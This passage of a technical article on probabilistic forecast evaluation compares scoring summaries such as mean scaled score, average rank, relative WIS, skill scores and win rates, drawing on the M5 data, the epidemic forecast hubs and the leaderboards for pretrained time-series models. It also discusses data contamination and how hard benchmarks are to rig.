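The length of the test period explains much of the disagreement. If the 0.99 quantile is correct and days are independent, sales have a 75% chance of staying at or below it on all 28 days. Most series therefore contain no spike, so the median score favours the model with the lower quantiles.

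For a product with sales spikes, the average rank can favour a much worse forecast. Suppose daily sales follow a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. The true 0.995 quantile is 6 units, but a Poisson forecast with the same mean puts it at 4. Sales exceed 4 on 1.8% of days, so a 28-day series has a 60% chance of never exceeding 4. The Poisson forecast has the lower loss on such series, so it wins on most series, although its expected loss is 50% higher. The negative binomial forecast would start to win on most series at 39 days.

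Corani and colleagues tested this on the real series by varying the length of the test period from 1 to 28 days. They fitted both distributions to each of the 30,490 series and compared them by average rank and by mean scaled score. The table shows which distribution did better on each measure.

| Score | Mean scaled score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Negative binomial | Negative binomial |
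| Pinball loss, levels 0.75 and 0.835 | Poisson | Poisson |
| Pinball loss, level 0.975 | Negative binomial | Poisson on short tests, negative binomial on longer ones |
| Pinball loss, level 0.995 | Negative binomial | Poisson |

At level 0.975, the average rank selected a different model as the test period grew, and ended up selecting the same one as the mean. This is good evidence that it selected the wrong model on the short tests. At level 0.995, it still selected the Poisson at 28 days, although the negative binomial's average rank was improving steadily. Corani and colleagues assume that the negative binomial would eventually have overtaken the Poisson, which fits the example above but goes beyond the data.

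Neither distribution is the true one for these products. If the negative binomial were, it should not score worse than the Poisson at levels 0.75 and 0.835 on both summaries. The better model therefore depends on the quantile level. A shop that stocks to the 0.75 quantile would do better with the Poisson, and one that stocks to the 0.995 quantile would probably do better with the negative binomial.

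Corani and colleagues found similar patterns in two smaller collections of monthly demand, one with 3,000 series and a 6-month test period, the other with 5,000 series and a 12-month test period. At levels 0.975 and 0.995, the Poisson had the best average rank at every length, while the negative binomial had the best mean scaled score. Because the model with the best average rank never changed, these collections give weaker evidence about which summary is right.

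### Does the choice of scale matter?

Critics of the mean scaled score usually object that the winner may depend on the scale. The M5 scale divides each miss by the product's average daily change in sales, which gives a lot of influence to products that rarely sell. A product that sells one unit every 20 days has an average daily change of 0.1 units, so a miss of one unit becomes a scaled miss of 10. For a product that sells about 20 units a day and typically changes by 5, a miss of 5 units becomes a scaled miss of 1. In the competition itself, sales weights kept slow products from dominating, but an unweighted average over the 30,490 series has no such safeguard.

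Corani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with three scales, all calculated from the training data:

- the average absolute change from one day to the next, as in M5;
- the average level of sales;
- the loss that the quantiles of the past data would have had on that same past data.

Average sales work as a scale for products with stable demand, but can mislead if some products are growing. If a product sold 2 units a day for years and now sells 20, its past average is far too small a scale, and its errors will count too much. The third scale is the loss a simple benchmark would have had on past data at the same quantile level. Using past data avoids dividing by a benchmark loss that happened to be unusually high or low in the test period.

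The same model had the better mean scaled score with all three scales at every test length. The percentage difference between the models was broadly similar, although the negative binomial's advantage tended to grow somewhat as the test period got longer. These results should reassure researchers who compare two similar models. They are less informative about very different methods, such as a neural network that fails on a few products and a simple model that does not, because the scale then determines how much each failure counts.

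Corani and colleagues do not settle how to test for significance in such large collections. With tens of thousands of series, the Diebold-Mariano test tends to reject equal accuracy even when the mean scores hardly differ. They suggest Bayesian tests of whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

### Forecast hubs and the problem of missing forecasts

Forecast hubs resemble competitions, but they collect forecasts weekly during an epidemic, mainly to inform health officials. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, since 2013, and similar hubs for COVID-19 started in the US in 2020 and in Europe in 2021. Teams submit quantiles, and the hubs score them with the weighted interval score (WIS), an average of pinball losses.

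In the 2023–24 season, FluSight asked teams to forecast weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead in 53 places: the 50 states, Puerto Rico, the District of Columbia and the whole country. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, counted 180,312 forecasts from 39 teams on 29 dates. There would have been 239,772 if every team had forecast every place, date and horizon, so about a quarter were missing.

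The missing forecasts make average scores misleading. Admissions in a quiet week in October are low and so is every team's WIS, while in January the scores are many times higher. A team that joins late or skips the peak therefore gets a different average from one that forecasts all season, whatever the quality of its forecasts. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), who evaluated the US hub's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, dealt with this by comparing the models in pairs:

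1. For each pair of models, keep only the forecasts that both submitted, and divide one model's mean WIS on them by the other's.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios against all the models, including a ratio of 1 against itself.
3. Divide the result by the same figure for a baseline model.

A value of 0.8 means roughly a 20% improvement over the baseline. The hubs' baseline is a naive forecast whose median is the latest observed count and whose spread is based on past changes.

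Suppose a season has as many quiet weeks as peak weeks. The baseline and model A forecast every week, while model B forecasts only the quiet ones.

| Model | Mean WIS, quiet weeks | Mean WIS, peak weeks | Mean WIS, all its forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Model A | 9 | 40 | 24.5 | 0.84 |
| Model B | 9.5 | no forecasts | 9.5 | 0.92 |

The plain averages make model B look 68% better than the baseline. Pairwise comparison corrects most of this error and ranks A ahead of B. But B's relative WIS of 0.92 still suggests an 8% improvement over the baseline, while B beats the baseline by only 5% on the weeks they share. The extra 3 percentage points come from the comparison with A. B is almost as good as A in quiet weeks, and A does very well against the baseline over the whole season. The calculation in effect assumes, without evidence, that B would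 have done nearly as well as A at the peak.

For the same reason, a model's relative WIS depends on which other models take part. If a second team submits forecasts identical to model A's, B's relative WIS improves from 0.92 to 0.90, although B's forecasts and the baseline's have not changed. These problems disappear when every team submits every forecast. A model's relative WIS is then its mean WIS divided by the baseline's, which equals one minus the pooled relative improvement.

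When a team missed a round, GEFCom2014 gave it a score close to its usual worst. This discourages skipping but requires the organiser to make up scores. Pairwise comparison uses only submitted forecasts, but a team can still improve its ranking by skipping the weeks it finds hardest. Evaluators can reduce this effect by leaving out models with many missing forecasts, or by reporting results separately for the periods in which most teams took part.

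### What the hub evaluations found

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths from the 27 models that had submitted consistently enough to compare. Two thirds of these models beat the naive baseline. The hub published a weekly combination of the submitted forecasts, which was the most consistently accurate from April 2020 to October 2021. The accuracy of single models varied a lot between periods, states and horizons, so a model's rank in one month poorly predicted its rank in the next.

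*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from the European hub, covering 32 countries over a year. On relative WIS, the combined forecast did better than 83% of the models for cases and 91% for deaths. Taking the median of the models' quantiles worked better than taking their mean, and this choice mattered more than how the hub weighted the models. A median is less sensitive to one team's extreme forecast, which matters when dozens of outside teams submit every week.

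Beating the baseline was harder for flu. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models did so in the first season, and 12 of 18 in the second. The combined forecast ranked second and then fifth. The difference between the seasons may be due as much to the baseline as to the models, because a forecast of no change is harder to beat when admissions are nearly flat than when they rise and fall quickly. Relative WIS values from different seasons are therefore not comparable.

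### Scoring the logarithm of the counts

On the original scale, the WIS grows with the size of the epidemic, so big states and peak weeks dominate the mean. A forecast of 4,400 admissions in California when 4,000 occur adds about 100 times as much to the total as a forecast of 44 in Wyoming when 40 occur. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding 1 to the forecasts and outcomes, to allow for zeros, and taking logarithms before scoring. The California and Wyoming forecasts then both score about 0.09.

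A second reason to take logarithms is that epidemics grow by multiplication. If admissions double in a week, a forecast of no change is off by the same amount on the log scale whether the count goes from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. Scoring on the log scale therefore measures how well a model predicts the growth rate. Taking logarithms doesn't change which quantiles are being forecast, so teams can submit the same ones under either score.

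Scoring on the log scale changes which errors matter most. Suppose one model forecasts 20 admissions at the start of a wave when 40 occur, and another forecasts 2,500 just after the peak when 1,500 occur. The second error is 50 times as large on the original scale (1,000 against 20), but the first is larger on the log scale (0.67 against 0.51). Bosse and colleagues found the same tendency in the European COVID-19 data, where the log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a rise and less to missing the fall after a peak. It also changed the ranking of the models.

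Which scale is better depends on what the forecasts are for. The original scale suits a national planner who must find beds for every patient, because it measures errors in numbers of patients. Bracher and colleagues defend it on similar grounds. The log scale is more useful to an official who wants early warning of a wave in each state. Publishing scores on both scales would show whether a model's rank depends on the choice.

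### Would the CRPS rank the teams differently?

The WIS uses only the 23 submitted quantiles, so differences between forecasts beyond the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles don't affect it. To see whether this matters, Wadsworth and Niemi fitted a full distribution to each of the 180,312 FluSight forecasts. They added 1 to each quantile and took the logarithm, then fitted a mixture of four normal distributions with a model that allows for error in the quantiles. They compared the CRPS of each fitted distribution with the WIS of the original quantiles.

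The correlation between the two scores was near 0.9 at every horizon. When Wadsworth and Niemi ranked the 39 teams by average score over the season, 16 had the same rank under both scores, and over half were within three places. Many teams could still have differed by four places or more, which is a lot for two scores that should nearly coincide. In the earlier flu season that Bracher and colleagues examined, the WIS on 23 levels agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS.

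The fitting step is a likely cause of the difference. The teams submitted only quantiles, so the CRPS depends on how well the fitted mixture reproduces each team's full distribution. Wadsworth and Niemi also dropped quantiles equal to zero before fitting, which affects forecasts for small states with few admissions. Some of the changes in rank may therefore come from the fitting and not from information missing from the WIS. The simplest way for a hub to avoid this uncertainty is to keep ranking teams by the score of their submitted quantiles.

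## Leaderboards for pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a single network that its developers have trained on a large number of series from many fields. Users apply it to new series without refitting it. Leaderboards score these models on past data, which is faster than waiting for outcomes as forecast hubs do, but the developers may have trained their models on the same data.

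### How fev-bench scores 100 tasks

Shchur and colleagues published fev-bench in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Its 100 tasks include daily sales at Walmart, hourly electricity prices and yearly tourism figures. Each model forecasts nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and the scoring works as follows:

1. For each series, average the absolute difference between each past value and the value one season earlier, such as the same month of the previous year. This is the scale of the series.
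2. Divide the pinball losses in the test period by that scale, add them up over the nine levels, and average over all series and test windows. This is the model's error on the task.
3. Divide the error by that of the benchmark, a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the last season.
4. If the ratio is below 0.01 or above 100, replace it with that limit. This is called clipping.
5. Take the geometric mean of the 100 ratios and subtract it from 1.

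The result is the skill score, a geometric relative improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. The leaderboard also reports each model's average win rate, which puts the models in the same order as their average rank.

Clipping limits how much a very large error on one task can lower a model's skill score. Suppose a model's error is 60% of the benchmark's on every task, so its skill score is 40%. If its error on one task rises to a billion times the benchmark's, the skill score falls to 36.9% with clipping and to 25.8% without it. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it gets the seasonal naive forecast's score for that task.

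### Where win rates and skill scores disagree

The table lists 14 of the 21 entries in the paper. The live leaderboard accepts new models, so its current order may differ.

| Model | Kind | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | Pretrained | 73.3% | 39.9% |
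| Toto-1.0 | Pretrained | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | Pretrained | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 67.4% | 39.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| TFT | Neural network trained for each task | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | Combination of classical models | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees trained for each task | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| AutoETS | Exponential smoothing | 33.0% | −26.8% |
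| LightGBM | Boosted trees trained for each task | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal naive | Benchmark | 19.6% | 0% |

Chronos-2 has the highest win rate and skill score, but further down the leaderboard the two rankings often differ. FlowState, Toto and TabPFN-TS are in opposite orders on the two measures. The statistical ensemble has a much higher win rate than CatBoost but a lower skill score, which happens when a model wins often by small margins and loses by large ones.

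Rankings by win rate and by typical error differ most for AutoETS, which wins slightly more often than LightGBM even though its typical error is 27% higher than the benchmark's and LightGBM's is 21% lower. AutoETS's central forecasts were 2.3% better than the benchmark's, so the problem is probably in its outer quantiles, which may have been far too wide on some tasks.

Some of the disagreements depend on how the tasks are weighted. Energy, retail and cloud computing supply 66 of the 100 tasks, so Shchur and colleagues recalculated both measures with equal total weight for each of six groups of sampling frequencies, and then for each of seven domains. They found the ranking nearly identical, which is true at the top, but both of these pairs changed:

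| Weighting | Toto and TabPFN-TS, win rate | Toto and TabPFN-TS, skill | Ensemble and CatBoost, win rate | Ensemble and CatBoost, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 72.4%, 69.7% | 40.8%, 41.5% | 45.5%, 34.4% | 20.7%, 23.0% |
| Equal frequency groups | 69.1%, 70.6% | 37.2%, 38.9% | 52.7%, 31.8% | 23.2%, 20.5% |
| Equal domains | 71.8%, 68.8% | 39.9%, 39.7% | 47.6%, 33.0% | 21.5%, 20.6% |

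TabPFN-TS scores better than Toto on both measures if each frequency gets equal weight, and worse on both if each domain does. The ensemble beats CatBoost on both measures under either weighting. A gap of a point or two in skill score is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

### Changing the benchmark

A skill score of 47.3% means that Chronos-2's typical error is 0.527 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. CatBoost's is 0.770 times. Dividing the two gives 0.684, so Chronos-2's improvement over CatBoost is about 32%. The same division works for any entry:

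| Benchmark | Improvement of Chronos-2 |
|---|---|
| Naive forecast that repeats the last value | 64% |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 47% |
| CatBoost | 32% |
| TFT | 22% |
| TiRex | 8% |

Dividing the two scores works because both are geometric means. With arithmetic means, the division gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model's ratios to the seasonal naive forecast are 0.4 and 0.8 on two tasks, and CatBoost's are 0.5 and 1.6. The arithmetic means are 0.6 and 1.05, and dividing them gives 0.57. But the model's ratios to CatBoost are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65. With geometric means, both methods give 0.63. The conversion is exact only if clipping changed none of the ratios.

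None of the 21 entries is a linear quantile regression. To compare these models with one, a reader could run it on the 100 tasks, calculate its skill score, and convert each published score with a single division.

By the same arithmetic, about half of Chronos-2's lead over TiRex comes from its use of covariates, such as promotions or weather, which TiRex ignores. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Chronos-2's skill score was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Over all 100 tasks, it would score about 45% without covariates, and its improvement over TiRex would shrink from 8% to 4%.

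### Resampling tasks

Shchur and colleagues check whether a model's lead could be due to the choice of tasks by drawing 100 tasks at random with replacement, recalculating the comparison between two models, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of every other model, but the difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 isn't significant.

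A bootstrap over tasks, unlike one over days, shows whether a lead would hold on another collection of similar tasks. The intervals are wide. *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a small model, pretrained on different artificial series, over the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard. One had a 3.3% higher CRPS, with a 95% interval from −1.2% to 8.2%.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the tasks are not independent. In fev-bench, four tasks use the same energy data set at four sampling frequencies, and 15 come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data. Drawing whole groups of related tasks would give more accurate intervals.

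### Tasks that a model has already seen

All the data in fev-bench are public, so a model may have trained on some of them. Developers have to report any overlap, and Shchur and colleagues replace the model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest model without such overlap or covariates when the benchmark was released. They replaced Moirai-2.0's results on 28 tasks, which partly explains why its skill score is so close to Chronos-Bolt's. When they instead left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that overlapped with at least one other model's training data, the order of the remaining models did not change.

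The replacement slightly lowers a strong model's score, which gives its developers a reason not to train on the test data, but it can raise a weak model's score. The pretrained model Sundial, for example, has a skill score of 33.4%, and reporting an overlap on every task would raise it to 38.9%. The rule also relies on developers to report overlaps honestly, since nobody has a reliable way to detect undeclared training data.

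Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem with TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks built from 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. This protects the first results, but later models can train on these data too. Organisers can keep test data secret or, as the hubs do, collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. Shchur and colleagues object that developers can't see where their model fails if the data are secret, and have to wait months for results if forecasts are collected in advance.

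### Rules that differ between leaderboards

*GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced the leaderboard that developers of pretrained models most often cite. According to *t₀* (2026), a paper on a pretrained model of that name, GIFT-Eval adds up the doubled pinball losses over all series and time steps of a data set, divides the sum by the total absolute value of the outcomes, and averages over nine quantile levels. It then divides this score by the seasonal naive forecast's score and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the 97 tasks.

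The total of the outcomes is the same for the model and the benchmark, so it cancels when the model's loss is divided by the benchmark's. Each task's score is therefore one minus the pooled relative improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. Series with large values dominate a task's score, whereas fev-bench scales each series by its own past.

| | fev-bench | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
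| Tasks | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Within a task | Mean scaled loss | Pooled loss | Mean over windows, variables and series |
| Across tasks | Geometric mean of clipped ratios, win rate | Geometric mean of ratios | Geometric mean of ratios |
| Data that models may have seen | Replaces declared results | Relies on developers' disclosure | Uses newly collected data |

Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were the best of 12 pretrained models on TIME for both point and distribution forecasts. They are also the top three on fev-bench. The agreement matters because Shchur and Abdul Fatir Ansari worked on both fev-bench and Chronos-2, while TIME comes from a different team and uses different data.

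Qiao and colleagues then took the geometric mean over single variables instead of tasks. This gave more weight to tasks with many variables and changed the rankings. They also divided the variables by type. Toto ranked third on series whose statistical properties drift over time but only sixth on stable ones. Chronos-2 was best on the stable series, but TimesFM-2.5 ranked above it on the drifting ones. Qiao and colleagues consider the right level of aggregation an open question.

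They also warn that a poor forecast can get a good score. In their example, TimesFM-2.5 had an error 34% below the reference in a test window, although its forecast missed the spikes in the series. This is weak evidence against the score, because if nobody can predict when a spike will come, the best median forecast leaves it out, and the information about spikes belongs in the upper quantiles. The highest quantile level on fev-bench and GIFT-Eval is 0.9, so neither can test how well a model forecasts spikes with a probability below one in ten.

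### One market or 1,887 customers

A method's rank can also depend on whether forecasts are scored on totals or on individual series. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) used monthly sales from Field Nation, a US marketplace where companies hire technicians. The company's own forecast took sales in the same month of the previous year and adjusted them for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods on the market total, where no method was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on 1,887 individual buyers, where 19 methods were significantly better.

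The two comparisons differed in their methods, test dates and error measure, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and dates. The forecast still ranked second on the total but 17th on the individual buyers, and weighting buyers by their sales barely helped. They attribute the difference in rank to aggregation, because the ups and downs of individual buyers largely cancel out in the total. The total typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, compared with 32% for the median buyer, which makes a simple seasonal forecast hard to beat on the total.

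When they then split the buyers into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups, the forecast fell from fifth by average rank on the total to 12th, 14th, 16th and 17th. In the M5 data, a similar forecast ranked first of seven on total sales and last on single products. It also went from first to last on Australian tourism, where even the single series are smooth, but only one of the six other forecasts was significantly better on the single series, which fits their explanation.

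The significance test on the total used 126 errors, compared with 66,068 for the buyers, so finding no significantly better method on the total is weak evidence that none exists.

The buyers' results also give a different winner for each summary:

| Summary of the scaled squared-error score | Best method |
|---|---|
| Mean | DeepAR, a neural network trained on all buyers |
| Median | TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained model |
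| Average rank | IMAPA, a classical method for intermittent sales |

Their average ranks, between 10.33 and 10.44, are not significantly different. DeepAR also needed more history than some buyers had, so its mean leaves out a tenth of the test cases. These scores are for point forecasts. When Islam and Mohammed ranked the 25 methods by an interval score, the correlation with the point ranking was 0.39, and on intermittent sales it was 0.02. But on the M5 data, with 7 and then 12 methods, it was 0.89, so they could not say what caused the disagreement at Field Nation.

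### Scoring rules and summaries

In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) tested 51 models on 101 data sets under dozens of scores. The data sets are for regression problems, such as predicting house prices, not time series forecasting. The order of the models changed with the scoring rule, and models that did well on point forecasts could rank lower on distributions. The order also changes on fev-bench, where TFT beats CatBoost on win rate and skill for quantile forecasts but loses on both for point forecasts.

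Changing how results were summarised across data sets affected the rankings less. Landsgesell and colleagues ranked the models by average rank and by a standardised score, which measures how many standard deviations a model is from the average model on each data set. The two rankings had an average correlation of about 0.97, with 0.99 for the CRPS and 0.95 for the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

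This is only partly reassuring. With 51 models, none can be more than about 7 standard deviations from the average, so the standardised score limits the effect of a very bad result much as ranks do. It also depends on which other models take part, because one very bad model raises the standard deviation and moves the other models' scores closer together. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranks would agree with a mean scaled score. A correlation over 51 models can also be high even if the top few change order.

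### How easily a developer could rig each summary

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on for it to rank first. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and doesn't change its other scores. They used two language model benchmarks: MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models. The table shows the share of tasks that the median model would have to be trained on to rank first.

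| Summary | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority (at least as good as each rival on half the tasks) | 51% | 50% |
| Average win rate | 78% | 92% |

The win rate was by far the hardest to rig, because perfect scores on a few tasks add only a few wins. Gordienko and colleagues did not test the geometric mean, but fev-bench's figures allow a rough calculation.

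Suppose a model has Chronos-Bolt's skill score of 38.9% and its loss is 0.611 times the benchmark's on every task. If it has memorised the outcomes of a task, its loss there is zero, and clipping raises the ratio to 0.01. Memorising four such tasks would lift it past Chronos-2. It would have to memorise 14 if the ranking used the arithmetic mean of the ratios, and roughly 65 to 75 if it used the win rate and the tasks were typical. Without clipping, one memorised task would be enough. The geometric mean is robust to very large errors but sensitive to errors close to zero. Raising the lower limit from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the number of memorised tasks needed from four to nine.

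Memorising outcomes exactly is an extreme case. If training on the test data only halved the error, the developer would need 22 tasks. The developer would also have to hide the overlap, because fev-bench replaces results on tasks where overlap is declared.

### Geometric mean, win rate or mean scaled score

Corani and colleagues recommend the mean scaled score because, on short test sets, ranks and medians can favour forecasts that are too narrow. This bias matters less on fev-bench than for TIME's rankings over single variables, where each ratio may depend on far fewer outcomes.

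A plain mean of scaled losses over all 100 tasks would give too much weight to tasks with large losses. If the typical scaled loss is 10 on a task with a steep trend and 0.5 on another, a 5% improvement on the first would cancel out a doubling of the loss on the second. Dividing the loss on each task by the benchmark's error on that task prevents this.

fev-bench already combines the two approaches. Within a task, where the series are usually similar, it takes the mean scaled loss, so a disaster on one shop's sales counts in full. It switches to the geometric mean only when it combines different tasks. This seems a sensible compromise, though it still understates failures on whole tasks. AutoETS's negative skill score reveals such failures, but its win rate does not. The win rate is most useful as a check on rigging, since a model that has memorised a few tasks would have a high skill score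 and an unremarkable win rate.

For a company choosing a model for its own series, which model ranks first may matter less than these disputes suggest. Islam and Mohammed compared ways of choosing a forecast for each buyer. They measured how much each one improved on the company's old forecast, as a share of the improvement from always picking the best method with hindsight. Averaging the forecasts of the three methods that had done best for each buyer in the past achieved 55% of that improvement. Using DeepAR for every buyer achieved 52%, and using the best method that could forecast all of them achieved 54%.
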